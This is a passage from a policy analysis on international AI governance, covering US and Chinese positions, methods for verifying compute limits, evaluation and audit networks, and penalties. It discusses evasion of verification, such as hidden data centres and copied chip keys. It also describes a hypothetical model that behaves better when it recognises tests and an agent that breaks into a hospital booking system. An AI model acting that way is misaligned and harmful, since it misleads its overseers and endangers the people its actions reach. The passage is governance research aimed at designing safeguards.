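The United States took part in the Seoul statement under President Biden, but under President Trump it has consistently refused to sign international texts on controlling AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits.

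Some of this is defensible. An international body could be slow, and a government that opposes its rules could still influence them. A country that leads in AI also has more to lose from a common limit than one that is behind. But Kratsios's answer does little to help a country such as Australia, which already uses American AI and still had to deal with the Medicare breach.

The United States objects to new global structures but continues to cooperate on technical matters. It is still a member of the International Network, and its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions without signing the result. The United States would probably accept an agreement on how to format test results or classify incidents more readily than an agency with powers of inspection.

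China raised a different objection when its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. Fu warned against forming a "clique" that forces others to take sides, and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, which are China's speciality.

The complaint about cliques has some basis, since the International Network does not include China. China has been more willing to sign texts open to all countries. It signed the Paris summit statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign, though the statement's pledges about "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI were too general to constrain anyone. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

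Open models would help with part of what the other governments want, because any institute can test one without the developer's permission. But a developer that openly releases its best model could not keep the Paris promise on shutdown after the release. Outsiders also learn nothing from open models about the models a company keeps for itself.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has rejected all cooperation. Washington objects to new global structures and Beijing to groups that exclude it, so it is hard to design a body that both would accept. A common technical standard that each country applied at home might come closest to satisfying them.

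The existing texts have two large gaps. They contain no request for developers to disclose how much compute they plan to use next, so governments would still learn about a much larger model only when the company chose to tell them. They also contain no penalties for breaking promises.

| Text | Evaluation | Disclosure | Audit | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies promise to assess severe risks | Companies promise to publish safety frameworks | Companies explain how outsiders take part, if at all | None |
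| Hiroshima code (2023) and OECD reports (from 2025) | Code encourages testing before and after release | Companies may answer a public questionnaire | None; the OECD does not check the answers | None |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Leaders ask for testing before deployment and independent evaluation | Leaders ask for transparent protocols and shared incident reports | Leaders ask UN members to explore a body that could enable verification | None |
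| Paris Call (November 2026) | Signatories promise a common framework | Developers promise to disclose capabilities, limits and known risks | Independent evaluation, which developers support "where appropriate" | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (created 2025) | Panel reviews existing evidence | No duties for companies | None | None |

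## How could rival states check each other's claims?

Japan could probably accept a British audit of a frontier developer, because the two governments already test models together. China has no such reason to believe an American evaluator who reports that OpenAI is keeping its promises, and the United States is unlikely to trust a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese developer. Readers of METR's reviews have to trust the conclusions without seeing the evidence. Allies may be willing to do that, but rivals will want to see the evidence, or at least know that it would be very hard to fake.

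Neither side wants to hand that evidence over. Two congressional committees concluded in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Members of Congress who believe this will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into an American lab. Chinese officials also have reason to refuse, because an American inspector could count the chips China had obtained despite US export controls. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has a mature body that can evaluate frontier models with authority, so both would also struggle to find inspectors.

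In September, the US and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system would work only if each government reported its incidents honestly.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, a group of Chinese, American and European researchers discuss three complementary approaches to verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on inspectors, proof-based verification on calculations that are hard to fake, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and buildings themselves. The researchers add that some tools are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and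 testing.

### From an aim to a checkable claim

Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. No inspector could confirm a goal such as "keep AI under human control". A checkable claim has to name something that leaves physical traces or records, along with a limit, a place and a date. For example, a state could claim that since 1 January 2027, nobody in the country has used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model without declaring it.

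In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a similar agreement, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither has to stop training, but each gives up some of its ability to surprise the other. Daley admits that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

Negotiators would still have to define almost every word of the claim. "Train" could mean only pretraining or also the reinforcement learning that follows. "In this country" would not cover a company that rents chips abroad. A developer could also stay below the limit by training a small model on the answers of a rival's large one, which the congressional committees fear Chinese companies are doing.

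Inspectors also cannot observe the absence of a secret training run, but they can count a country's chips and ask what each one was doing. If those uses account for all the country's computing power, none is left for a secret run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking what the known chips do.

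### Oversight by inspectors

Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, read electricity bills and usage logs, and interview staff. Whistleblowers could tell them about sites missing from the official list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 tools for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates physical inspection as usable today. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors learn little about the weeks between visits.

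The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can find out essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. A developer could therefore run an undeclared training job in front of inspectors and tell them the computers were answering customers' questions.

Inspectors may learn much more than the agreement requires. Daley's examples include how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley therefore wants the inspected country to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. However, Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether such safeguards would work against a hostile state.

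Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for the missing tools. The easiest data centre for inspectors to check would be one that had been switched off.

In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to switch back on. Without them, a strict agreement could interrupt the ordinary AI services that more and more people rely on.

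### Proof from the training itself

In proof-based verification, the developer produces evidence of how it trained a model, and the other side checks it. In one design, proof of learning, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records which data it used between snapshots. The other side then reruns a random sample of these intervals and checks that each rerun produces the next snapshot.

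The verifier does not have to repeat the whole run. Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 intervals and fakes 50 of them. If the verifier reruns 60 intervals, the chance of missing every fake is about:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The verifier, using about 6% of the original compute, has roughly a 95% chance of catching the developer. If the developer fakes only five intervals, the chance drops to about 26%.

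In practice, exact replay is difficult in systems tuned for speed, as *OVIG*, a 2026 paper on verifying training, explains. The verifier would therefore have to tolerate small differences between the replay and the original run, and a careful cheat might exploit that tolerance.

Replay also requires the model's parameters and training data, which the developer most wants to protect. Ansari describes a proposal to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. For routine training of large models, these proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to deploy.

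*Training Witnesses* (2026) offers a newer design for dealing with an untrusted developer, even one that controls the whole training process and colludes with the program that prepares the proof. That program produces a record that others can check with little computation by recomputing short digital fingerprints, and the record reveals little private information. But the design assumes a trusted verifier with the full starting state of the training run, and Washington and Beijing may struggle to agree on who that should be.

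Even a perfect proof covers only the training run that the developer declares. A valid certificate for a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not rule out a larger run in another building. Proof-based tools therefore cannot support a claim that no larger run took place unless someone also accounts for the chips.

### Checks on chips, power and networks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity at the factory and track it until someone destroys it. This is feasible because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A country could cheat by diverting chips in transit or not declaring chips it bought before the registry began. An accurate registry would reveal how much computing power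 each country has, which some governments would rather keep secret.

A trusted server can check whether a chip is at its registered location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. An owner might still cheat by copying the chip's secret key to a machine closer to the server and having that machine answer.

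Compute metering would count the operations each chip performs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters, but engineers built them for debugging rather than to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari reports an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. Each country would also have to trust meters in chips the other had designed. A state could secretly alter the design at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

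Some recent chips also support confidential computing, which means they can run a job in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works at a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. According to Ansari, the H100 chip's version does not support jobs spread across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

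Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* discusses tools such as network taps and power monitors. Amodo is developing verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but equipment outside the chip does have the advantage of not requiring a new generation of chips. However, it gives imprecise information about what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

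| Tool | Readiness, according to Ansari | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now | Disguise the job or hide the site |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Present the load as other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Divert chips or leave old ones undeclared |
| Location check by software | Needs engineering, but no basic research | Copy a chip's key to another machine |
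| Compute metering on the chip | Needs research; no working prototype | Tamper with the meter or its design |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | Leave the run undeclared |
| Joint cryptographic approval of large runs | Only an idea | Use chips outside the scheme |

These ratings are one researcher's assessment of published work, and intelligence agencies or chip companies may have made more progress in secret. Still, the tools that would help rivals most tend to be the least mature. Ansari estimates that the key ones would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Ansari also estimates that between 2032 and 2036, chip production could become less concentrated and training easier to distribute, which would make it harder to get everyone to use chips with meters.

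### Checking one claim

Suppose China claims that nobody there has carried out an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP since 1 January 2027. The United States would want a list of China's AI chips, which it could compare with factory output and sales records. For each declared site, it would want usage logs, power readings and a random sample of jobs to rerun. It would also have to search for undeclared sites. China would want the same from the United States.

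Chip records would leave a large gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, although it looked only for large ones.

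How much this matters depends on how quickly a hidden site could complete a forbidden run. The following table assumes each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about the rate of an H100 in training.

| Chips at the hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days |
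| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days |

At the higher limit, the sites that are easiest to hide are too slow to be useful. Anyone cheating would need to run about 10,000 chips for most of a year, and a site of that size has cooling equipment that is conspicuously large for such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They caution that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis.

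Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state disguised one, for instance by putting it inside a factory that already draws steady power day and night, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think others could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

A country could also divide the work among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would need the same 289 days if they lost no efficiency by working together, and each would have cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's. At present they would lose some efficiency, and it is unclear whether training across sites can keep up with the frontier. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites exchanged updates only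 once every 38 minutes, which makes their traffic harder to recognise.

Other methods require no secret building. A developer could disguise training as customer traffic at a declared site, rent chips in a third country, or finish its run on 31 December 2026.

A clean search would still be worth something. Suppose, purely for illustration, that satellites have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, sales and electricity records 40%, and informants 30%. If these chances are independent, the site escapes all three with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. An American official who first thought there was a 20% chance that China was hiding such a site would then revise it to:

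(0.2 × 0.21) / (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

The official's suspicion falls from one in five to one in twenty. That might be low enough for an agreement to give each other advance warning, but probably not for one in which a single secret run could decide the contest. The calculation is also optimistic in treating the three methods as independent, because a state hiding a site would try to defeat them all at once.

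Verification also has to be fast, because a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a training run in a month. Finding the site after someone has copied the model would be too late to prevent the run. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for demanding an inspection.

A lower limit would be much harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Even 100 chips, which fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling outside, could reach it in less than a year.

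Negotiators can be reasonably confident about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If negotiators lower the limit to keep up, inspectors have to search for sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings.

### What arms control can teach

The usual model for this kind of checking is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track the nuclear material that countries declare. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are expensive, countable and dependent on a few suppliers. But uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so border detectors can pick them up, whereas chips give off no such signal. A trained model is even harder to control because it can be copied.

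Another difference between nuclear and AI inspection probably matters more over time. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, so nuclear inspectors can keep looking for the same thing. AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites to provide the same assurance.

The best reply to these doubts is that large data centres are hard to hide. They are a little like missile silos, which are big, stay in one place and show up on satellite images. Daley contrasts silos with biological weapons, which can be made in the same fermenter as beer or vaccines. Frontier data centres share some of this problem, because satellites can find them but cannot show whether they are training a model or serving customers.

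Arms control also suggests a more realistic standard for security. Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Even a state with excellent laboratories would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one.

Even with better instruments, states have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from their science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

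Daley expects similar disputes over AI and thinks they could escalate. A country that fears spying limits access, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily prevent this, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also infer a lab's research schedule from its power use. Tools that confirm a claim while revealing little else are therefore more valuable than tools that only collect more information.

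Scientists can help by testing such tools together before governments negotiate. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider verification research a suitable area for rivals to work on together. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Shih and colleagues also discuss how to develop tools that both countries trust.

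The US and China have cooperated much less on AI. A 2024 meeting between the two governments in Geneva stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. MacCarthy and Schonander want future delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts, and they want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become negotiations like those over arms control.

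Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also doubts how much arms control can teach. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that verification has to assume attempts at evasion and that a model may act differently when tested. A model's awareness of a test is a serious problem for claims about its behavior, but much less so for claims about compute, because it does not change the number of chips in a building.

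American and Chinese engineers could run a joint experiment without waiting for a treaty. They could train a small open-weight model on a neutral cluster, using public data, and deliberately include a few violations to see which verification tools detect them. Neither country would have to reveal secrets, and both would learn how often the tools miss violations or raise false alarms.

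## How could evaluation, disclosure and audit be joined into one system?

Governments already have some version of almost every part of a joint system, but they have no reliable way to pass results from one body to the next. They also have not agreed on who should run it. Researchers have proposed a consortium of developers and evaluators, a network of national bodies, and an international agency.

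### A consortium, a network or an agency

In the consortium proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a developer would apply before training a large model. If the model was likely to reach new levels of capability, evaluators would test and attack it throughout training. If it was likely only to match existing models, they could use tests already shown to work. The consortium could also assign the evaluators, because a developer that chose its own could pick a lenient one. Evaluators would be accredited for particular risks and charge fixed prices, which might require an exemption from American antitrust law.

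Large developers could capture the consortium. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that it could become a lobbying group if developers or evaluators gained too much power. They suggest that members with a conflict of interest could join without helping to make decisions or standards. That would help, but unless a law required access, a developer could still threaten to leave and withdraw access to its models.

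The United States may create a national body with a similar weakness. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the AI industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA is the body that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves, under the supervision of a government agency.

In a network, each national regulator or testing institute would act under its own law but work to common standards and recognise the others' results. Britain, for example, could accept that a Japanese test was sound but still decide for itself whether the model was safe enough to sell, or it could accept Japan's decision as well. Countries can agree much more easily to accept only each other's tests. This still avoids most duplicate testing and leaves each country in control of its own market.

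Few countries are ready for either kind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, but more than half had such arrangements for taking part in international work on standards and evaluation.

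The most ambitious design is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the new agency set standards, monitor developers and data centres, and help its members benefit from AI. That help would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

Belfield would pair the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that signed it would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country whose oversight the agency had not approved. Stockpiling chips would not help a country for long, because they go out of date within a few years.

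Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep needing much more training compute, and says the case for these plans would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that. This has started to happen, judging by the modest training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But companies also need advanced chips to run models for millions of customers, so access to chips would still be a strong incentive.

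Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead recommends a system centred on the United Nations. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The world could therefore end up with two rival agencies.

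The Shanghai agreement shows that governments can found an organisation quickly, but giving one the right to inspect takes much longer. According to Belfield, the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not agree on a model for its inspections until thirteen years after it was founded.

| | Consortium | Network of national bodies | Agency with a chip agreement |
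|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Evaluators and developers, working with governments | National regulators and testing institutes | States |
| Powers | Accredits and assigns evaluators, but relies on governments for enforcement | Each member uses its own law | Sets standards and monitors companies; members restrict chip exports |
| Access to secrets | Whatever developers allow, unless a law requires more | Whatever each country's law allows | Remote monitoring at first, inspections later |
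| Cost | Probably the lowest; funding is undecided | Moderate, with each country paying its own staff | Probably the highest, because of inspectors and chip tracking |
| Speed | Perhaps months for a pilot with one developer | Partly exists; laws on sharing could take a few years | Years or decades, in Belfield's view |

The network looks like the best place to start, because its members already test models together and it needs no new global structure of the kind Washington opposes. It could also adopt the consortium's best idea by assigning evaluators itself. But each member would depend on the others' competence, a problem aviation has dealt with for decades.

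### What aviation can teach

When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials rely largely on Kenya's regulator to have licensed the pilots and checked the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, helps to justify that trust by auditing the national regulators, which inspect the airlines themselves.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider ICAO the best existing example of an organisation that includes both auditors and those they audit. In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed a related system in which countries would have to meet common safety standards to keep access to the international AI market. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that an international body could help countries meet the standards, and that this help would make the threat of exclusion fairer.

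ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains how the audits work. For the audits of 2022 to 2024, auditors had a list of 790 questions about such things as a country's laws, the training of its inspectors and its investigation of accidents. They left out questions that did not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The score is:

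effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

If all 790 questions applied to a country and 543 of its answers were satisfactory, it would score 68.7%, almost exactly the world average at the end of 2024. That average had risen by about six points in ten years.

In aviation, countries do better at passing safety laws than at acting on them. They averaged 78% for their basic aviation laws but only 57% for resolving known safety problems. In western and central Africa, the figures were 83% and 36%. An AI network that recognised a member because it had passed a good law could therefore be trusting a regulator that rarely fixes known problems.

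Regulators can also get worse. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, scores had risen in 50 cases and fallen in 39. Between 2005 and 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and reached each member once. Since 2013 it has monitored countries continuously and chosen audits partly by risk. AI regulators would need repeat audits too, probably more often than aviation regulators because the technology they oversee changes faster.

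A small country can delegate some of its safety work to a regional organisation or another country, but it remains responsible for the result. Kenya could likewise share an AI testing team with its neighbours and still decide which models to allow.

Some evidence suggests that these audits save lives. Fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began in 1999, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

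Even if regulators were audited, the models would still need to be checked. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve frontier models through a process based largely on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft designs. A national regulator could do this while an international body audited the regulator. But because a model may change within weeks, whereas an aircraft design may stay in use for decades, approval would have to lapse after significant changes to the model.

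The analogy is weakest on legal power. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but most AI testing institutes cannot require developers to give them access to a model. An ICAO-style audit would probably rate Britain's AI Security Institute very highly for technical skill and very poorly for enforcement. The network would therefore have to connect institutes that can test models well with regulators that can compel developers to cooperate.

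### Following one model through the system

Suppose an American company trains a model called Heron in the United States, runs it from data centres in Canada and sells it in the European Union. The company expects to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and the American thresholds.

#### Notice before training

Three months before training starts, the company sends one notice listing the planned compute, start date, expected capabilities and countries involved. Belfield would also have developers explain in advance why the training run is acceptably safe.

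The European Commission's AI Office is the obvious recipient of these notices, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold. But a company can meet that deadline and still give very little warning, and the Commission has no agreed way to pass the notice on to Canada.

The start date of a training run is valuable to competitors, so Canada and the United States could receive a less precise notice, for example that the company will train a model of roughly a given size in the first half of the year. That would be enough for them to reserve staff and prepare tests.

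#### A test at an agreed level

The three governments have agreed to examine a model more closely once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Halfway through Heron's training, evaluators estimate that it can complete 30-hour tasks, but the plausible range is 15 to 60 hours, so they cannot tell whether it has reached the threshold. The governments need to agree in advance how to handle this case. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as reached whenever the top of the range is above 40 hours, and let the company pay for more tests to narrow the range. Some models would get extra scrutiny they did not need, but that seems better than arguing about statistics while training continues.

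CAISI, the American federal testing centre, could run the test only if the company agreed. The AI Office has stronger powers, but it is legally uncertain whether they apply before a model goes on sale. A single system would still need a clear right to test unreleased models and a common danger level, which the International Network has not set.

If all three governments tested Heron for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, the company would face nine full evaluations. Instead, each government could lead on one risk while another repeated a tenth of the tasks as a check, which would take the equivalent of 3.3 evaluations. Brundage and colleagues note that governments have already begun to specialise according to their national priorities and expertise. The repeated tenth is worth the extra work because three institutes found the error in Singapore's 2024 maths score by comparing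 separate runs.

Another problem with sharing the work is that a developer might take its model to the weakest institute. Suppose two institutes would each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time and a third would miss it 40% of the time. A developer that could choose the third would have a 40% chance of a false pass. If the network assigned one institute at random, the average chance would be 20%. If the third institute and one of the others both ran full tests, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the ability only 4% of the time.

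Institutes that use the same software will often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The network should still choose the evaluator and save double testing for the most serious risks. It could also recognise institutes for one kind of test at a time, as the consortium would with its accreditation, because an institute might be excellent at testing in several languages but poor at testing for hacking.

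#### From the test to the audit

Because Heron may have reached the agreed level, the company now has to list every version in use, where each one runs, what it can access and what safeguards it has. It also has to say how much it plans to scale up next. The AI Office can already ask for much of this about a model on sale, but no rule requires it to do so in response to an international test result.

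The list shows that the company's engineers have been using an early version of Heron with access to internal servers, so the auditors start there. They find that the monitoring system described in the company's safety framework covers the version meant for customers but not the one the engineers use. The company had to produce the list only because of the test, and without the list the auditors might have spent their time on the version that was already well protected.

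The auditors also check whether the evaluators tested the right model. They compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model's parameters with fingerprints of the copies in Canada and inside the company. The Canadian copy does not match because the company has compressed it to save money. The compression may be harmless, but the test result does not automatically apply to the compressed copy, so evaluators rerun a small set of tasks on it.

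The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluations separate what a model could do from the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. This division suits the system because the institutes can measure Heron's hacking ability without safeguards, and the auditors can check whether the safeguards work wherever Heron is running.

The AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. Canada would not have to accept either result. The three governments would need to agree on a standard, the level of assurance they require and who appoints the auditor. If the company appointed the auditor, the network would have the same problem with lenient auditors that it had solved with evaluators.

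#### A confidential report and a public summary

The auditors write a full report for regulators. Under the European Code of Practice, the company already sends the AI Office a report on its model, but no general arrangement exists for sharing such reports with CAISI or Canada's institute. The governments would need laws or agreements that allow this sharing, penalize leaks and ban using the information to help domestic companies.

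Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. If ten regulators each had a 1% chance of leaking the full report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

That is nearly 10%, compared with about 2% if only two regulators held it. The full report could therefore stay with the AI Office and CAISI. Canada would receive the test results, the auditors' conclusions, the conditions under which those conclusions hold, and details of any weakness affecting its data centres. If Canadian officials needed more, they could read the full report in a secure room without taking a copy.

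Even careful rules may not satisfy companies. Belfield notes that in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have just as much to protect, so a small trial with one willing developer would be a sensible first step.

The public summary would say what the auditors checked, what they could not check and whether they found serious problems. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests that national institutes keep a shared register of safety claims, showing who audited each one and under what restrictions. A customer could then see, for instance, that auditors had checked Heron's monitoring but not its security against theft. Nobody maintains such a register yet, but the repository promised in the Paris Call could become one, since its signatories have not said what it will contain.

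Each government then decides for itself how much risk to accept. Canada might let the data centres run Heron straight away, while the EU insists on stronger filters before it goes on sale. Both have accepted the same evidence, but each keeps control of its own market. The company still has to meet different requirements in different places, but it no longer has to prove the same facts three times.

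#### Tests after release

Once Heron is on sale, institutes would rerun the agreed tasks on the public version whenever the company updates it or someone finds a new way to get better performance from it. Their results could also show when the company has to update its report to the AI Office under the European Code.

The institutes would still not see how Heron behaves with real customers. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that evaluation becomes "safety theatre" if the developer knows how a model behaves both in tests and in use but regulators see only the tests. Heron might recognise the institutes' tests and behave better in them than it does with customers. Auditors working inside the company could reduce this risk by examining a sample of real sessions, with customers' names removed, and telling the institutes how often they found behaviour that the tests had missed. The voluntary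 arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI might allow something similar, but no international agreement provides for it.

#### An incident alert

Five months later, an agent running on the Canadian servers for a German customer breaks into a hospital booking system in Australia. If the breach counts as a serious incident under the European Code, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. California's definition would probably not cover the breach unless someone was hurt, and neither set of rules requires anyone to warn Australia.

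The missing link is small. Each country would need an office that answers at any hour, and developers would have to alert it as soon as they knew that an agent had entered a system there. The first alert could be brief, giving the affected system, the time, the model version and what the company had done to stop the agent. The full investigation could follow. Australia would not have to belong to the network to receive an alert, since the hospital needs the warning either way.

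The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with a shared set of details that countries can adapt to their own rules. But the World Internet Conference judged that only about a quarter of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It suggests learning from emergency exercises such as the one the World Health Organization held in April 2026. A rehearsal would show whether a warning reaches the right people quickly, which did not happen after the Medicare breach.

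Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to another model from computer security, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which connects public and private teams around the world and has to agree on new standards quickly. Much of an AI alert would be ordinary security information, so the same teams could probably handle it, but they would need AI specialists to explain why the agent had attacked the hospital.

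Canadian officials could make sure the data centre kept its logs. Auditors would check whether the company's monitors had missed the break-in or whether someone had ignored an alarm. The institutes would then build a safe copy of the booking system and test whether the corrected Heron still attacked it. They would run the same test on rival models, whose developers could fix the problem before their agents reached a real hospital.

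## What happens when a developer or a country does not comply?

Suppose auditors find that Heron's developer saw an alarm before its agent broke into the Australian hospital system, and ignored it. The company has broken a rule, and a fine or a ban might make it behave better. But the regulator might do nothing, perhaps because it lacks staff or wants to protect a national champion. Or the country where the company trains its models might refuse to join the system, or leave it. Larger fines wouldn't solve either problem. Other governments would need to press the regulator to act, and a country outside the system would need a reason to join.

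### What a developer stands to lose

Before the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover under the AI Act, it must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. OpenAI reportedly has revenue of about $50 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation:

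$1 million / $50 billion = 0.00002, or 0.002%

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies this cap to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*. Illinois has the same limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

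| Scheme | Maximum penalty | Share of $50 billion | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | 3% | 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% | About 10 minutes, then about half an hour |
| White House accord, Seoul commitments, Paris Call | None | 0% | None |

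California would have to prove 1,500 violations, and get the maximum penalty for each, to match the European figure of $1.5 billion. But the Commission calculates its limit from revenue in the previous financial year, and OpenAI has grown so fast that the limit for a fine in 2026 would be much lower than that.

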